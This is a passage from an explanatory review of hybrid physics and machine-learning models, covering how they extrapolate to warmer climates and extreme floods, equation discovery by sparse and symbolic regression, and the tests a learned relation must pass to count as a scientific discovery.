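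The transformed inputs did not help with every change of conditions. When Beucler and colleagues moved from the cold ocean planet to a cold planet with continents, the transformed inputs reduced the network's error from 1,098 to 297, but linear regression had a lower error of 242. When they moved in the opposite direction, the transformed inputs raised the error from 247 to 312. Inputs designed to cancel the effect of warming evidently do not always cancel other differences.

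All these tests were offline. Lin and colleagues tested relative humidity online, by running each network inside the warmer climate model for a year:

| Inputs | Runs that finished the year |
|---|---|
| Specific humidity | 4.5% |
| Relative humidity | 13% |
| Relative humidity, plus north–south wind, ozone and the sun's angle | 23% |
| Relative humidity, plus heating and moistening at the previous time step | 14% |

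They conclude that such choices help, but that training data from several climates are still needed. They did not transform temperature or evaporation, however, so the full set of transformed inputs might have done better. Good performance in the original climate was also a poor guide to performance in the warmer one. Among the runs that finished in both climates, excluding networks with specific humidity, errors in the original climate explained 40 per cent of the variation in temperature errors in the warmer climate and 25 per cent of the variation in humidity errors.

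### Learning which inputs to use

It took expert knowledge and some trial and error to find these transformations. Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, let a network look for them. An encoder turns the temperature and water content at each height into three numbers. A second network uses two of them to predict how clouds and convection move heat and water. Training minimises

(1 − a − b) × reconstruction error + a × prediction error + b × distance between climates

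The distance term compares the encoder's numbers in the original climate with those in a climate 4 degrees warmer. For a single number, the distance is the average gap between the two climates' values after each set is sorted and paired in order. If the values are 1, 2 and 4 in one climate and 2, 3 and 6 in the other, the distance is (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or about 1.3.

An encoder could make this distance zero by always outputting the same numbers, but they would then contain no information. The reconstruction term discourages this by requiring a decoder to recover the original temperature and water content from all three numbers. The third number can hold information that differs between the climates, because neither the distance term nor the prediction uses it.

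The method needs temperature and moisture from the warmer climate, but not the heating or rainfall they produce there. A modeller could take these inputs from an ordinary climate model, without relying on a fine-grid simulation for the response of clouds to warming. Liu and O'Gorman trained each kind of model five times and report these average R² values:

| Model | Original climate | 4 degrees warmer |
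|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

CERA was also the best of the three at reproducing very heavy rain (above 300 mm per day) in the warmer climate, though it produced too little rain between 40 and 300 mm per day. Its advantage over the hand-made inputs is uncertain. When Liu and O'Gorman retrained the models to predict the same kind of outputs as in the earlier study, CERA and the hand-made inputs performed about equally well in the warmer climate. Results with the hand-made inputs also varied less between training runs.

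Matching the input distributions does not guarantee that the same input has the same effect in both climates. Liu and O'Gorman acknowledge that some processes may have no climate-invariant form. They have not yet tested CERA online, where the networks with relative humidity mostly failed to finish.

### Seasons as a substitute for climate change

Tests on simulated warm climates take a lot of computation and usually cover only a few scenarios. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes training on one season and testing on another, which requires no new data.

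They first checked whether seasons are a reasonable substitute. They trained up to 200 small networks per region on reanalysis data to predict monthly rainfall. One version of each network was trained on the cooler season and tested on the warmer one, while the other was trained on data from 1979 to 1988 and tested on data from 2019 to 2025. In three of four regions, networks that did better across seasons also tended to do better across the decades.

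They then applied the test to seven network designs for learned climate-model components, including five leading entries from the 2024 competition. They trained each design separately for every combination of four seasons, four regions and three random starts, which made 336 networks. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they divided each network's error by the error of a network trained on the test season. If a winter-trained network has an error of 6 in summer and a summer-trained one has an error of 4, the ratio is 1.5.

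For every design, the ratio generally rose with the difference between the seasons' input distributions. Exceptions included some outputs for which another season provided better training data than the test season itself.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also compared ways of predicting the radiation that reaches the ground. A physical model with 38 adjustable parameters lost the least accuracy in new seasons but was the least accurate in the season used for fitting. They then combined several small networks, each handling a physically distinct situation, such as clear or cloudy sky, and receiving only the inputs relevant to that situation. This combined model lost less accuracy than the other networks and was much more accurate than the physical model in the original season. Specifying which inputs matter in each situation helped here, even without specifying the equations.

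The seasonal test is a convenient way to find fragile models, but passing it is limited evidence of how a model will perform in the future. The test assumes that the same physical relation holds in every season and only the inputs change, so it cannot show how a model would respond to changes that hardly appear between seasons, such as the long-term rise in carbon dioxide.

### What prescribed physics preserves

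NeuralGCM is a hybrid model that uses prescribed equations for the movement of air around the globe and a learned component for the remaining processes. Its training data cover 2001 to 2018. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) raised the sea surface temperature by 2 and 4 degrees and ran three 36-year simulations at each temperature. They compared the results with those of seven conventional models whose oceans were 4 degrees warmer.

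| Change per degree of ocean warming | Conventional models | NeuralGCM, +2 degrees | NeuralGCM, +4 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature near the surface | 1.05 degrees | 0.97 degrees | 0.75 degrees |
| Global precipitation | 3.4% | 4.2% | 4.1% |

These global averages are reasonable, given how far 4 degrees lies outside the training data. NeuralGCM also reproduced the strong warming high in the tropical troposphere, the layer of the atmosphere where weather occurs. It did worse on the circulation. The conventional models moved the southern westerly winds towards the pole by 0.38 degrees of latitude per degree of warming, whereas NeuralGCM moved them 0.64 degrees towards the equator. The prescribed equations for air flow could not prevent this, because the flow also depends on heating from the learned component.

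When Chen and colleagues warmed the sea without changing carbon dioxide or ozone, the air above the tropical troposphere cooled much more in NeuralGCM than in the conventional models, probably because NeuralGCM relied on a relation that no longer held. In recent decades, rising carbon dioxide has warmed the surface and, together with ozone loss, cooled the stratosphere. NeuralGCM receives neither gas as an input, so they suspect that it learned to associate warm seas with a cold stratosphere. In their heat budget, most of the excess cooling comes from air rising faster and expanding, so the learned association would have to act partly through the circulation.

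### Floods larger than any in the training data

Floods provide a more direct test because river gauges recorded what happened. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, used records from 531 US catchments. They trained models only on years when the flow never exceeded the five-year flood, a level that a river exceeds on average once in five years, and tested them on years when it did. They left a one-year gap between training and test periods to keep test data out of the training.

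They compared an LSTM, the sixteen-copy HBV hybrid with two daily parameters, and a single HBV calibrated separately for each catchment. Over all days in the test years, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV. For flood peaks up to the 25-year level, the LSTM had slightly smaller errors than the other two.

Above that level, the LSTM and the hybrid were about equal, with smaller differences between them than between random starts of the same model. For the rarest floods, even plain HBV did about as well, but all three models, trained only on smaller floods, had errors close to 60 per cent.

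The hybrid did have slightly smaller errors in the most extreme cases, and it could produce higher peaks, because an LSTM has a ceiling. Its last layer calculates the flow as

Q = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

where b and the weights w are fixed after training and each hidden state h lies between −1 and 1. The flow can never exceed b plus the sum of the absolute weights. If b is 5 and three hidden states have weights of 20, −15 and 10, the ceiling is 5 + 20 + 15 + 10 = 50, however much rain falls.

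The LSTM in the study had a calculated ceiling of 83.9 mm per day, and its highest prediction was 78.9 mm. In seven of the ten catchments with the largest errors within a wet Pacific Northwest group, the rarest floods exceeded that ceiling. HBV and the hybrid can produce larger flows because HBV's stores have no upper limit and its water balance must account for any additional rain.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues removed large floods from the training data, which made this problem worse than it would normally be. An LSTM trained on all the data would have a higher ceiling, and few rivers would reach it. But a fixed ceiling is still a serious flaw, because an engineer designing a dam for a thousand-year flood needs predictions for floods larger than any on record.

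### When the prescribed form is wrong

The same study shows how prescribed equations can make predictions worse. In the dry central United States, the LSTM tended to do better than the hybrid. Heavy rain there can run straight off the surface, but HBV sends all water through stores that release it gradually, which flattens the predicted flood peak. The hybrid's network can speed up the response by changing the daily parameter β, but in intense storms β reached its allowed limit. HBV's gradual release of water would also explain why Yang and colleagues' extra equation for surface runoff helped most in small, dry catchments.

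Even a correct law can cause errors if the data are wrong. In two Oregon catchments, the river carried away more water during a major flood than the gauges recorded as rain. If the gauges missed some of the rain, the water balance kept the hybrid's prediction too low, as it may have done in some British catchments. Melting snow could also explain the extra water, in which case the error came from HBV's snow equations.

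Prescribed physics therefore helps a model extrapolate when that physics still holds in the new conditions and governs the quantity being predicted. The water balance meets both requirements for large floods if the rainfall data are good, but HBV's slow stores do not meet them for a desert storm. The hybrid did better in regions without gauges, but this was a test on new places and does not establish how the hybrid will handle new extremes.

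### Choosing a test that matches the use

A random split of the data mostly tests interpolation. A modeller who needs to extrapolate should withhold from training the kind of case the model will face, such as the largest floods, one season or a whole region.

Villumsen, Huusom and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes*, did this for a tank in which citric acid crystallizes as water evaporates. They had data from seven batches, each with different starting conditions and operator actions. They withheld one batch at a time, chose the network's settings using only the other six, and then predicted the withheld batch from its starting conditions. The errors below combine temperature and mass, multiplied by 100:

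| Model | Error on training batches | Error on withheld batches |
|---|---|---|
| Equations only | 2.77 | 3.32 ± 1.01 |
| Equations with a linear correction | 1.85 | 1.88 ± 0.61 |
| Equations with a network correction | 1.79 | 2.27 ± 1.96 |
| Networks in place of the evaporation and heating equations | 1.20 | 2.91 ± 2.77 |
| Polynomials in place of known physical properties | 2.33 | 13.4 ± 2.49 |

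The networks that replaced the equations fitted the training batches best, but the linear correction predicted new batches best and with the least variation between them. It multiplies each prescribed rate by a simple function of temperature and water content, so it cannot bend sharply outside the data. With only seven batches and such varied results, its advantage over the network correction is uncertain. The polynomials failed more clearly, because they replaced well-known relations such as the one between temperature and vapour pressure.

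This kind of test is for choosing a model. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues recommend training the final version on all available data, including the extremes.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A model can also check its inputs while it runs. In a coupled model, this can stop a small error from growing, because a bad prediction may push the next inputs further from the training data. For example, in *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model* (2022), adding learned corrections to the winds caused temperature errors that grew quickly within seven days and eventually made the simulation unstable. *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection* (2022) reports that, with a detector for unfamiliar inputs, a model could use wind corrections without becoming unstable, which improved its temperature and rainfall predictions.

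The 2025 convection scheme of Heuer and colleagues, which falls back on ICON's conventional scheme when the network's own error estimate is high, calculates the network's share of the prediction as

λ = 1 − (q − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

Here q is the percentile of the estimated error among the estimated errors from the validation data, the modeller sets the limits p₀ and p₁, and λ stays between 0 and 1.

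In one-year runs with limits of 10 and 60, the mixture's error in average rainfall by latitude was 0.387 mm per day, compared with 0.491 for the conventional scheme and 0.600 for a network on its own. This comparison is biased towards the mixture, because Heuer and colleagues chose these limits from many candidates for giving the smallest error on this measure. The network on its own also came from a different training run, without penalties for breaking conservation laws. Still, the mixture reduced the false second band of tropical rain that both of the other versions produced.

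The network's average share was 67 per cent, but it would have been about 35 per cent if conditions in ICON had matched the validation data. Heuer and colleagues take the difference as a sign that ICON's conditions differ considerably from those in the training data, which came from another climate model. Yet the network's error estimates were lower in this unfamiliar model. That could be because ICON produces more of the stable, dry conditions in which convection is easy to predict, or because the estimates are unreliable outside the training data. The same network produces both the prediction and the error estimate, and Heuer and colleagues acknowledge that a separate detector might be more reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

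Returning to the conventional scheme has another drawback in climate projections. If the simulation relies less on the network as the climate warms, its biases gradually shift from the network's to the conventional scheme's, and part of the projected change may come from that shift.

Checking whether inputs resemble the training data, or estimating error from old data, cannot reliably detect a change in the relation between inputs and output. If someone paves a catchment, the rain and temperature still look familiar, and the estimated error stays low. The modeller will notice the change only by continuing to compare predictions with new measurements.

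## When does a learned relation count as a scientific discovery?

A modeller who knows what relation a network has learned can judge whether it is likely to hold in new conditions. To identify the relation, someone has to turn the fitted weights into a claim that other people can check, such as a curve or an equation.

The simplest way to examine a learned relation is to plot it. In the bucket model, the modeller feeds NN(S) a range of storage values and plots the outflow for each. Shen and colleagues expect that simply visualising learned relations can provide insights. They also warn that interpreting a network's response to site attributes is risky, because there are few measurement sites and the network tends to overfit them. Plots get harder to interpret as the number of inputs grows, because plotting a curve for one of ten inputs requires fixing the other nine, possibly at a combination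 that never occurs.

### Turning a fit into an equation

Sparse regression looks for a short formula. Brunton and coauthors introduced the best-known version, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). *SINDybrid* (Di Caprio and Leblebici, 2025) applies it only to the unknown part of a model and keeps the equations that people already trust.

Suppose an ecologist knows that prey X multiply at a rate of 0.8 per month when left alone, but not how predators Y reduce their numbers:

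dX/dt = 0.8X − h(X, Y)

The true loss in this example is h = 0.5XY, with prey counted in hundreds and predators in tens. Subtracting the measured rate of change from 0.8X gives the loss at four moments:

| Prey X | Predators Y | Measured dX/dt | Loss, 0.8X − dX/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.63 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 3 | −2.07 | 4.47 |

Because of measurement errors, the losses differ slightly from 0.5XY. The regression works as follows:

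1. List candidate terms for the loss, here X, Y and XY.
2. Fit all of them together by least squares. The result is 0.05X − 0.03Y + 0.49XY.
3. Drop every term whose coefficient is below a chosen threshold, say 0.1. Only XY remains.
4. Refit what remains, which gives 0.498XY. With longer lists, repeat the last two steps until no more terms drop out.

Di Caprio and Leblebici penalise the sum of the absolute coefficients instead of using a threshold. They also penalise the number of equations that receive a correction, because noise would otherwise make every equation seem to need one. They tested the method on a catalytic reaction, a fermentation and a predator–prey system, with up to 20 per cent noise or as few as five samples per experiment. The resulting models had an R² above 0.85 on validation data.

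Whether a coefficient is small enough to drop depends on the units of measurement. If the ecologist counts single animals instead of hundreds and tens, the first fit becomes 0.05X − 0.3Y + 0.049XY. A threshold of 0.1 would then keep the false Y term and drop the true one. Rescaling the candidate terms to similar sizes before fitting helps avoid this.

The list also has to contain the right term. Suppose each predator eats X/(1 + X), because a full predator stops hunting. A list with only X and X² can give the formula 0.667X − 0.167X², which is easy to read and matches the true values at X = 1 and X = 2. But at X = 4 it predicts that predators eat nothing, while the true value is 0.8.

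Symbolic regression builds formulas from variables, constants and operations such as multiplication and division, so it doesn't need a list of finished terms. Over many rounds, it keeps the formulas that fit well without being too long, then alters and recombines them. It could find X/(1 + X), but the search is slower for large data sets.

Noise is a problem for any method that works from measured rates of change. If two readings 0.1 days apart have errors of 0.01 in opposite directions, the calculated rate is off by 0.2 per day. Chesebro, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations*, therefore train a universal differential equation and then run sparse regression on its smooth output.

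### Finding known laws again

Chesebro and colleagues tested this approach on a chaotic electrical circuit whose equations are known. They treated one of its three equations as unknown and added noise five times as large as the signal to one of the three measured quantities. Sparse regression on the noisy data failed at all five penalty settings they tried. Regression on the trained model's output found the correct form of the equation, but not the correct coefficients.

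Chaotic systems are hard to train on because tiny errors grow until the simulated and measured curves have little in common. Chesebro and colleagues add a term to the equations during training,

K × (measured value − simulated value)

which keeps pulling the simulation back towards the data. If errors grow at a rate of 0.1 and the term acts on every variable with K = 0.25, they shrink at a rate of 0.15 instead. If K is too large, even a wrong model seems to fit, so the final equation has to pass its tests with the term reduced or removed.

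Recovering a known equation shows that a method can work, but it isn't a discovery. The researchers know the answer, and that knowledge can influence which variables and candidate terms they include. In 2023, for example, Lemos and coauthors used a network with Newton's laws of motion built in to recover his law of gravity from planetary orbits.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network without those built-in laws would acquire them by learning to predict orbits. Kepler had described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

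F = G m₁m₂ / r²

This law also applies to many problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network used in chatbots, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions in systems outside the training data with an R² above 0.9999.

Vafa and colleagues then used a probe to test what the network learned easily. In Newtonian mechanics, what happens next depends on the state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They made 100 small data sets whose outputs were simple functions of the state, trained a copy of the network on each, and compared the copies' predictions for other orbits. If the network relied on the state, the copies should have made similar predictions for orbits in similar states. Instead, their predictions were often similar for very different states and different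 for very similar states.

In a more direct test, they trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. They included two known forces from every test system, so that the masses, which don't change within a system, would not be the obstacle. Symbolic regression then searched for a formula that matched the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

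F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't contain the distance at all.

For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple method the true state and let it predict each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on those predictions found Newton's law in all five samples, so the formula search was adequate. The simple method had an advantage over the network because it didn't have to work out the state from a series of positions. Symbolic regression also returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple law, so the strange formulas don't necessarily describe a rule inside the network. Still, if the network had learned gravity, its predictions should not have led to five different laws.

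Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the network's design. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by initially random numbers, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and a network can't calculate distances without accurate positions. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to limit the build-up of errors. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had.

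To obtain Newton's forces, they also had to restrict the network to the most recent positions. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Two positions and the force per unit of mass, which gives the acceleration, are therefore enough. A network given a long record can predict the orbit by continuing the ellipse, without representing the force.

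Liu and colleagues correctly describe the restriction as a simple and general assumption, but they also knew that it suited the problem. A modeller studying an unknown process may not know whether the recent past is enough. In a catchment where groundwater responds to rain from years ago, the same restriction could hide the process.

Language models raise another difficulty, because their training text already contains the laws they might seem to discover. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without telling the models that the latter numbers were forces. Across five solar systems, most of the models' force predictions were poor. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result is weak evidence about what language models can do now. But it shows that a model won't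 necessarily apply a law that is in its training text.

A correct answer would also be hard to interpret, since the model might have recalled Newton's law. An experimenter could rule this out by simulating planets under an invented force, such as one inversely proportional to distance to the power 2.3, and checking whether the model finds that exponent. Xia's AI agents were designed to take their hypotheses from the literature, so the refined river model's good scores in Australia suggest that the agents chose useful hypotheses, but not that they discovered a new process.

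### Rivers, oceans and clouds

Shen and colleagues cite the river roughness that Bindas and coauthors learned from one downstream gauge. Roughness, n, appears in Manning's equation for the speed of the water, which for a wide channel is approximately

speed = depth^(2/3) × slope^(1/2) / n

The curve learned from data on the Juniata River basin in Pennsylvania shows lower roughness in larger catchments, which agrees with hydrologists' handbooks. The data added a roughness estimate for each of 582 stretches of river, without anyone having to inspect their beds.

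The training favoured part of this result by penalising roughness values outside the published range and, more weakly, departures from a steady trend among catchments smaller than 500 square kilometres. Training on different eight-week periods produced different levels of roughness. In tests with artificial data, the method recovered the general trend but was unreliable for the smallest and largest catchments. Bindas and coauthors had no measurements of the true roughness for comparison and don't claim to have found it. The evidence supports a rediscovery of the general trend, not a new law. In *Enhanced Continental Runoff Prediction through Differentiable Muskingum-Cunge Routing (δMC-CONUS-hydroDL2)*, Bindas, Song and colleagues (2024) extended the model to the continental United States, where other landscapes offer a harder test of the curve.

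The distinction between old and new is less clear for ocean eddies, swirling currents that are too small for the grids of many climate models. In 2020, Zanna and Bolton applied sparse regression to a detailed ocean simulation and found a short formula for the eddies' effect on the larger flow. The formula improved a coarse version of an idealised ocean model. Four years later, Jakhar and coauthors ran similar searches on simulated turbulence and repeatedly found a formula that can be derived by hand with a series expansion of the averaged flow. The ocean formula is closely related to it. Zanna and Bolton therefore seem to have found a known kind of approximation and shown that it was useful for ocean eddies.

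Grundner and coauthors' 2024 equation for cloud cover, the cloudy share of a grid box, is a stronger candidate for a new relation. Modellers already calculated cloud cover from quantities such as relative humidity and condensed water. Symbolic regression on a storm-resolving simulation added a dependence on how relative humidity changes with height, which helps represent thin cloud layers over the ocean. The equation has only 11 adjustable numbers, but its R² of 0.94 is comparable to that of neural networks. It also transferred well to reanalysis data after the researchers readjusted those numbers, which suggests that its form is more general than its coefficients. However, cloud cover in a reanalysis also comes largely from a model, so direct observations would be a stronger test.

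### New equations for groups of neurons

Chesebro and colleagues used their method to look for equations that nobody had derived. Existing equations for the average activity of a large group of neurons assume that every neuron connects to every other, but in the cortex only about 1 to 5 per cent of possible connections exist.

They simulated networks of 1,000 neurons with different shares of these connections and trained a neural network to correct the equations for the firing rate and the average voltage. Sparse regression then converted the corrections into formulas. The correction to the firing rate's rate of change is

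φ₁s + φ₂rs + φ₃vs + c₁

where r is the firing rate, v the average voltage, s the synaptic activity, and φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and c₁ are fitted constants. They fitted this formula to a network with half of the possible connections, and other densities require further tuning. The neural network generalised better. After training on networks with 30 to 90 per cent of the connections, it still reproduced the activity at 5 per cent.

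The learned equations predict faster rhythms and less synchronised activity when connections are sparse. The change in rhythm matches what neuroscientists already knew about densely and sparsely connected parts of the brain. Chesebro and colleagues checked the prediction about synchrony against existing recordings from one densely connected region in rats and two sparsely connected regions, one in rats and one in humans. The dense region was the most synchronised, as predicted.

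With only three regions, the dense one would rank first a third of the time by chance. The recordings also differed in species, electrodes and behaviour. Chesebro and colleagues call the comparison a consistency check, not causal validation. They say a decisive test would need measured connectivity or controlled disturbances within a common preparation. The equations are new, but so far the direct evidence for them comes from simulated neurons.

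### Does better prediction explain anything?

Shen and colleagues expect learned components to reveal unrecognised connections, because scientists can keep the equations they trust and learn one doubtful process at a time. In *Deep Learning, Epistemic Uncertainties and the Inexact Sciences*, Beven (2026) agrees that better prediction is an important result, since it shows that hydrologists have more to learn. But they can't tell from the improvement alone what they have missed, because the network may have learned either a process that the equations lack or a systematic error in the data.

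Suppose 60 per cent of the rain and snow in a catchment reaches the river in every season, but the gauge misses a fifth of what falls in winter. For every 100 mm of winter precipitation, the gauge records 80 mm and the river carries 60 mm. A learned runoff function will then convert 75 per cent of the recorded precipitation into runoff in winter and 60 per cent in summer. The predictions improve, and a plot of the function shows a seasonal change in runoff, even though only the gauge's error changes with the season.

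Beven cites an earlier study that multiplied the rainfall in each storm by a factor chosen to improve a model's fit. The factors ranged from 0.5 to more than 3, which seemed physically unrealistic and probably reflected errors in both the data and the model. Networks can compensate for the same errors less visibly. Beven also doubts that they avoid equifinality, in which different models fit the data about equally well.

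Beven thinks this matters most for predictions about a changed climate or landscape. Hydrologists once hoped that physically based models would handle such changes, because their parameters would be easy to adjust. But the models did not represent the processes realistically enough, and their parameters were too hard to estimate.

Beven proposes looking for new knowledge in the catchments where even neural networks predict badly. Researchers who report high median scores tend to ignore these failures, but investigating them could show whether better measurements or different equations are needed. In dry regions, for example, a few rain gauges may miss the pattern of a storm, or averaging over the whole catchment in a model may hide where the ground was already wet.

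Shen and colleagues have a good method for producing a candidate relation that is more specific than anything a plain LSTM offers. But the British river experiments showed that a learned component can also compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. Beven's objection therefore applies to hybrid models too, until someone tests the learned relation beyond checking the accuracy of the original predictions.

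### Tests of a proposed discovery

A relation should stay much the same when the modeller refits it with a different random start, period of data or network design. The orbit network's force formulas failed this kind of test, and only the general trend of the river roughness relation passed. Stability alone is weak evidence of a discovery, though, because a spurious relation can also be stable, as in the rain gauge example.

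Agreement with independent measurements of the process is better evidence. Roughness is a good candidate for this check because it can be calculated from a river's measured depth, slope and velocity. If a wide stretch of river is 1 metre deep and has a slope of 0.001, and the water moves at 0.8 metres per second, Manning's equation gives a roughness of 0.0316/0.8, or about 0.04. Measurements on a few dozen stretches of different sizes could support or refute the learned curve. A wrong model would have to be able to fail this check, unlike the comparison with soil moisture data that the NonSense model also reproduced.

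A successful new prediction is even more convincing, especially if existing theory predicts something else or nothing at all. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune close to the position that others had calculated from Newton's law of gravity and irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Kepler's ellipses alone would not have been enough to calculate that position. Researchers should state such a prediction before they examine the data, because if they compare enough quantities, some will agree by chance.

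If researchers claim that a relation is causal, it should also predict what happens when someone changes the input. According to Manning's equation, halving the roughness doubles the speed of the water at the same depth and slope. An engineer could test this by clearing weeds from a channel and measuring the speed. The learned curve of roughness against catchment area could not predict the effect of clearing the weeds, because the area stays the same. The curve may still be a real regularity and help estimate roughness where nobody has measured it, but it doesn't explain what makes a river rough.

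Scientists in some fields can't run such experiments. Nobody could move a planet to test Newton's law of gravitation, but the law correctly predicted the motion of comets and the position of an unknown planet, neither of which Kepler had used to find his ellipses.
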